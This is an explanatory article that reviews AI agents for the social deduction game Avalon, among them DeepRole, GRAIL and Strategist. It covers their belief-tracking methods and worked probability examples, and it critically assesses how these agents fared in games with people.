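Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built DeepRole for five-player Avalon with Merlin and the Assassin. The program keeps a probability for every possible assignment of roles. There are 60 of these, because there are ten possible evil pairs, either member of the pair can be the Assassin, and any of the three good players can be Merlin. Write $\rho$ for an assignment and $h$ for the public record of the game. DeepRole's belief is

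$$b(\rho\mid h)\;\propto\; b(\rho)\,C(\rho,h)\prod_{i}\pi_i(h\mid\rho).$$

Here $b(\rho)$ is the starting probability of 1/60, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that player $i$ would have acted as they did if they held the role that $\rho$ gives them. $C$ is 1 if the assignment fits the record and 0 otherwise.

The program needs $C$ because it calculates each player's probability separately. Suppose Sofia and Uma go on a quest that fails. If both were good, each would have played a success card, so at least one of them must have played a fail card. The program can rule out that both are good only by considering them together, because either one could still be good individually.

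To choose its moves, DeepRole uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the basis of poker programs that have beaten professionals. The program works through the possible continuations of the game many times, playing every role itself. After each pass, it compares each action $a$ in an information set $I$ with its current mix of actions there and adds the difference to a running total called the regret:

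$$R^{T}(I,a)=\max\!\big(0,\;R^{T-1}(I,a)+v^{T}(I,a)-v^{T}(I)\big).$$

$v^T(I,a)$ is the value of always choosing $a$ in pass $T$, and $v^T(I)$ is the value of the current mix. Both are weighted by the probability that the other players' moves lead to that point. In the next pass, the program chooses each action in proportion to its regret.

In an invented example, Uma is on a quest, and her regrets are 30 for the success card and 10 for the fail card. In the next pass, she will play success 75% of the time. The simulated good players respond by trusting members of successful quests less, which makes success less valuable to her and changes how often she plays each card. DeepRole thus learns when to hide its role without anyone programming it to bluff. It plays the average of its strategies over many passes. With two opposed players, that average approaches a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't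 guaranteed to with five.

Avalon has at least $10^{56}$ information sets, so DeepRole can't search to the end of the game. It stops at a later team proposal and uses a neural network to estimate how likely good is to win under each assignment of roles. There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of successful missions, failed missions and proposals already rejected. Serrino and colleagues trained them backwards from the end of the game, so that each could learn from the networks already trained. Training took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and used no human games.

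The researchers also tested two reduced versions. In one, the networks estimated each player's expected result directly instead of first estimating the good team's chance of winning. The other made the same change and also removed the logical check $C$. The full agent performed best, and the version with both changes performed worst.

### DeepRole's games with people

DeepRole played on ProAvalon.com, an online Avalon site. People knew which players were programs. They could chat freely, but DeepRole ignored the chat. The table shows how often the fifth player in a game won, depending on who the other four were.

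| Other four players | Fifth player | All games | As good | As evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | DeepRole | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% |
| People | A person | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 46.9% | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| DeepRole | A person | 38.8% | 25.6% | 57.8% |

Serrino and colleagues conclude that DeepRole outperformed people both as a teammate and as an opponent. DeepRole played only 80 games with four people, so the evidence from those games is weak. It was also evil in 43 of them (54%, compared with the usual 40%), and evil players win more often. If it had been evil at the usual rate, it would have won about 58% of the games. That is still ten points above the human rate, but luck could explain the gap.

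The evidence from tables with four copies of DeepRole is much stronger. A person joined them in 1,451 games and did about eight points worse than a fifth copy, on both sides. However, the copies ignored everything the person wrote, so the result shows only that DeepRole was better at Avalon without discussion. The researchers describe the site's players as avid but had no measure of their skill.

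Videos by players on the site show that DeepRole could hide its identity when it played Merlin and find Merlin when it played the Assassin. In one game, it played Merlin and voted against teams it knew to be good, which exasperated its human teammate but made it look as if it didn't know who was evil. In another, a human Merlin kept proposing teams without any evil players, and DeepRole, as the Assassin, correctly guessed who Merlin was.

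### Counting the possible evil pairs

We can do the deduction at the core of such programs by hand, using the invented game with Ravi, Sofia, Tom, Uma and Viktor but leaving out Merlin and the Assassin. Two of the five players are evil, so there are ten possible evil pairs. Each player belongs to four of them and therefore starts with a 40% chance of being evil.

When Sofia and Uma's quest fails with one fail card, at least one of them must be evil, which eliminates the three pairs containing neither: Ravi and Tom, Ravi and Viktor, and Tom and Viktor. If one fail card is equally likely whether one or both quest members are evil, the seven remaining pairs are equally likely. Sofia and Uma each appear in four of them, so the chance that each is evil rises to 4/7, or 57%. The other three players each appear in two, so the chance for each falls to 2/7, or 29%.

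This is the view of an observer without a role. Tom knows that he is good, so he starts with only six pairs and a 50% suspicion of everyone else. After the quest, five pairs remain. His suspicion of Sofia and Uma rises to 60%, and that of Ravi and Viktor falls to 40%.

This simple count assumes that people play in a way that makes a team with one evil member as likely to produce exactly one fail card as a team with two. If each evil player independently plays a fail card with probability $f$, a lone evil member produces exactly one fail card with probability $f$, and a pair does so with probability $2f(1-f)$. These are equal only if $f$ is one half. If $f$ is 70%, a pair would often have produced two fail cards, so the observer's suspicion of Sofia and Uma rises only to 55% each. If evil players always play fail, Sofia and Uma can't both be evil, and the figure is 50%.

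Now suppose Sofia, Tom and Viktor go on the second quest, and it also fails with one fail card. This rules out the pair of Ravi and Uma. Under the original simplification, the observer's probabilities become:

| Player | At the start | After quest 1 | After quest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia | 40% | 57% | 67% |
| Uma | 40% | 57% | 50% |
| Tom | 40% | 29% | 33% |
| Viktor | 40% | 29% | 33% |
| Ravi | 40% | 29% | 17% |

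Uma and Viktor are the evil players in this game, but Sofia is now the main suspect because she was on both failed quests. The calculation is correct, but two quest results are not enough to identify the evil pair. The observer also needs evidence such as votes and what players say.

Some language models fail at even simpler cases. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob fail one quest and Carol and Dave fail another. There are only two evil players, so each team must include one, and Eve, the fifth player, must be good. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not reach this conclusion, though larger models did.

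### Why speech is harder to count

The rules determine which pairs could have produced a fail card, but not what players say. Suppose Sofia says after the first quest that Uma is evil. To use this as evidence, the observer has to estimate how likely Sofia would be to say it if she were good and if she were evil.

If a good Sofia would accuse Uma 80% of the time and an evil Sofia 70% of the time, the accusation raises the observer's suspicion of Uma only from 57% to 60%. If an evil Sofia would accuse her just 20% of the time, it raises suspicion to 81%. The same accusation can be almost worthless or strong evidence, depending on how often an evil player would make it, and no table of rules gives that rate. The rate also changes as players adapt, because an evil player who knows that accusers seem trustworthy will accuse more often.

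*CSP4SDG* deals with this by having a language model translate each statement into a constraint. Quest results are hard constraints that eliminate role assignments. Statements such as a claim to be Percival are soft constraints, which make the assignments that agree with them more likely without ruling out the others. Vague suspicions and votes have less weight. Ordinary code then calculates the probabilities.

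In recorded human games, seen from a Servant's position, the code gave players' true roles an average probability of 56% using only hard evidence and 60% when it also used speech and votes. A language model that read the same record and answered directly gave them 13%. Random guessing would give 33%, so the model probably had trouble with the task or the format as well as the deduction. Adding the code's results to the model's prompt didn't help it from this position, and larger models did about as badly.

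### GRAIL: a probability model that listens to a language model

GRAIL, the agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, divides the work in a similar way but also plays the game. It plays only on the good side, in six-player games with two evil players and no special roles.

GRAIL tracks how likely players are to be evil with a factor graph, a network of variables linked by rules and probabilities. For each player, a small neural network uses the teams, votes and quest results so far to estimate the chance that the player is evil. The researchers trained it on more than 100,000 online games between people, leaving out the chat, but found that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough. A standard algorithm then combines these estimates with the rule that exactly two players are evil.

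The language model reads the chat and outputs whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. The harness turns this into a starting probability of $0.5+\beta$, $0.5-\beta$ or 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.2, an answer of "up" multiplies the odds that a player is evil by $0.7/0.3$. Ignoring the limit of two evil players, a suspicion of 50% becomes 70%, and one of 20% becomes 37%. The researchers keep $\beta$ small early in the game, when players have little evidence for what they say.

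The language model also writes GRAIL's messages, but it doesn't choose teams or votes. When GRAIL leads, it proposes a team of the players it rates least likely to be evil. After the first round, it approves a team only if it rates every member more likely to be good than evil.

### GRAIL's games with novices

The researchers tested GRAIL with 44 college students in a computer lab. Three people and three agents played in each game. Two of the people were evil, and the third person and all three agents were good. Each of the 15 sessions had two games, one with GRAIL and one with agents that used OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini without a factor graph, and the researchers alternated the order. In one session, a fourth agent replaced an absent participant.

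Participants weren't told that some players were programs. The researchers ran two groups at the same time, so everyone saw six people in the room, and they delayed the programs' messages to imitate typing. Some participants still noticed that they were playing with programs.

The good side won 67% of its games with GRAIL (10 of 15) and 27% with o4-mini (4 of 15). The 95% intervals are wide (42% to 85% and 11% to 52%), and the researchers' own test of the difference gives $p = 0.054$, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Votes provide more data, and GRAIL was significantly better than both o4-mini and the human players at rejecting teams with evil players and approving teams without them. Evil players also rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than those of the human good player, at 3.9 versus 3.6 on a five-point scale.

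The researchers describe GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat people in a controlled study. The result needs several qualifications:

- The opponents were novices, and the study had no games in which people filled all four good roles. It therefore can't show whether GRAIL did better than people would have done in its place.
- GRAIL had three of the four good places. A team needs four of six votes, so three copies that agree can block any team. Since the copies use the same network and see nearly the same evidence, they probably agreed often.
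- Without Merlin, the good side had no secret to protect, so GRAIL could say what it suspected without helping an Assassin.

The researchers also found that GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively and that its copies repeated one another.

### Where the winning deductions come from

The researchers tested GRAIL without the language model's judgments and without the factor graph, in games among agents, using three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. With the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter model, GRAIL still won 75% of 40 games when it ignored the chat in forming its suspicions. When it relied only on the model's reading of the chat, it did much worse with the smaller models. The full agent did best at every model size.

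The researchers also recalculated GRAIL's suspicions with different values of $\beta$. With the smallest model, giving the chat more weight lowered the accuracy of the suspicions from 0.89 to 0.76. With the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, the accuracy hardly changed. The language model helped GRAIL reach confident conclusions a round or two earlier, but most of the deduction came from the graph.

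This applies only to games among agents. Against people, GRAIL's estimates of who was evil depended more on whether it used the chat, which the researchers take as a sign that human conversation carries more information. They didn't test a version without the language model's judgments in the human study, so the effect of those judgments on the win rate against people is unknown.

A large reasoning model can do the deduction about as well without a factor graph. The full-size DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, won 71% of 80 games as the good side against four kinds of opponents. GRAIL, which combines GPT-4.1 with a factor graph, won 75%, or three more games. But R1 produced about 11 times as much output, and its turns were slow enough to make play with people awkward, so the factor graph still saved computation and time.

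These models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones should reason better. But current models still made many mistakes in Saad and colleagues' test, so a probability model might help them too.

A later experiment shows how hard it is to tell why such a tracker helps. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added one to agents playing nine-player Werewolf. In 200 matched pairs of games, the good side won 20.5% without the tracker's probabilities and 39% with them, a difference far too large to be luck.

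But the agents' actions agreed with the tracker only about 21% of the time. The good side also gained more when only the werewolves received the probabilities than when only the good side did. If better deduction explained the improvement, the reverse should have happened. Gao and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gain to the probabilities. The comparison version may account for part of it, because its prompt still asked agents to think about beliefs but no longer supplied any.

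### Strategist: strategies written as code

GRAIL learned from human games, but in *Strategist*, Light, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to get good strategies from a language model and practice games alone. Several of them had also worked on AvalonBench.

The Strategist agent has a language model write a short Python function that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. A Monte Carlo tree search then uses the function to look ahead. Because the function is ordinary code, it takes almost no compute to run, unlike the language model that PokéChamp uses to score positions.

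The language model improves the function in small steps. After practice games, the harness finds the positions where the search's estimate differed most from the final result, describes them in words and asks the model for ideas. The harness queues these ideas, adds one at a time to an existing function, and tests the new version in games against other good versions. If an idea raises the win rate, the harness gives it a higher score and is then more likely to try it on other functions. It chooses between proven and untried ideas with the same kind of rule that Foul Play uses to choose moves.

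Before the agent speaks, it privately answers a worksheet of questions that the model writes and improves. On one worksheet for Merlin, the agent has to come up with a remark that casts doubt on the evil players without accusing them directly.

Using GPT-3.5, Strategist won 61% of its games against ReCon but only 52.5% against a simpler ReAct agent, a difference that could be due to chance. Light and colleagues also report that Strategist beat DeepRole by 44% to 33%, but they used a new version of DeepRole trained on only 160 practice games. The original networks learned from 5.4 million solved positions. The comparison therefore shows that Strategist learns quickly from few games, but it is weak evidence of which finished program plays better.

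Ten graduate students experienced in Avalon each played six-player games with five copies of Strategist, with roles assigned at random. The students won 36.7% of 30 games and Strategist won 33.3%, which the researchers describe as matching human performance.

These win rates are hard to interpret. A six-player game has four winners if good wins and two if evil wins, so the average win rate across all six players can't be below 33.3%. If the figures cover all six, evil must have won almost every game, and a player's result depended mainly on their role. The paper doesn't report results by role.

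It is also unclear how much the players talked during the test. According to the paper's appendix, each student played one game with conversation and three without, which would make 40 games. The results cover 30, which matches the number of silent games, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Participants' ratings suggest that Strategist was better than people at concealing its role and worse at deduction and cooperation. Its votes also varied less by role, so they revealed less about which role it had. But the participants rated the agents while an experimenter rated the participants, so the two sets of scores may reflect different standards.

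### Training the language model to read and persuade

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on the games themselves instead of adding a separate tracker. When they rewarded a model only for winning at Avalon, its average win rate during training was about 25%, and its progress was unsteady in every role except the Assassin. It improved steadily in that role because the Assassin's result often depends on a single deduction, Merlin's identity. The model also learned to say very little as the Assassin before making that guess.

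The researchers then trained all the players on one side together and rewarded them for identifying roles and for moving votes in the right direction. In Avalon, that side's win rate rose from almost zero to between 65% and 75%. The opponents were other language models, and people took part only by rating transcripts of Werewolf games.

In a related test without training, Zhang and colleagues prompted language models playing on the good side in Werewolf to state their beliefs about roles, to plan their influence on others, or to do both. Doing both raised the win rate of all five models, by 3 to 13 percentage points. Planning influence alone lowered one model's win rate from 21% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that persuasion can hurt when the suspicions behind it are wrong, because it unites the group against the wrong player. This supports GRAIL's division of work, in which a more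 reliable method reaches the conclusions and the language model argues for them.

### Playing the evil side against people

DeepRole has the best record as a deceiver. Playing with four people, it won 29 of its 43 games as an evil player (67%), while people in the same position won 60%. The 95% interval for DeepRole's win rate runs from 53% to 80%, so it may have been no better than people. In another 856 games, one person playing on the good side faced two evil copies of DeepRole and won only 26% of the time. But DeepRole deceived people only through its votes, team choices and quest cards, and never had to answer an accusation.

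Strategist is the only one of these language agents that played evil roles against experienced people. Each game had only one human player, so copies of Strategist always held at least one of the two evil roles. The study doesn't report results by role, so it's unclear how well they deceived other players, and at most ten of the games included conversation. GRAIL has never played an evil role.

GRAIL's developers expect deception to be harder to add than detection was. Their agent estimates who is evil, but lying well or playing Merlin also requires estimating what each listener currently believes, including about the speaker. Saad and colleagues' collection of games labels what strongly suspected players probably think others believe, for example that an ambiguous statement will delay an accusation. Developers could use these labels to train or test an agent that tracks listeners' beliefs.
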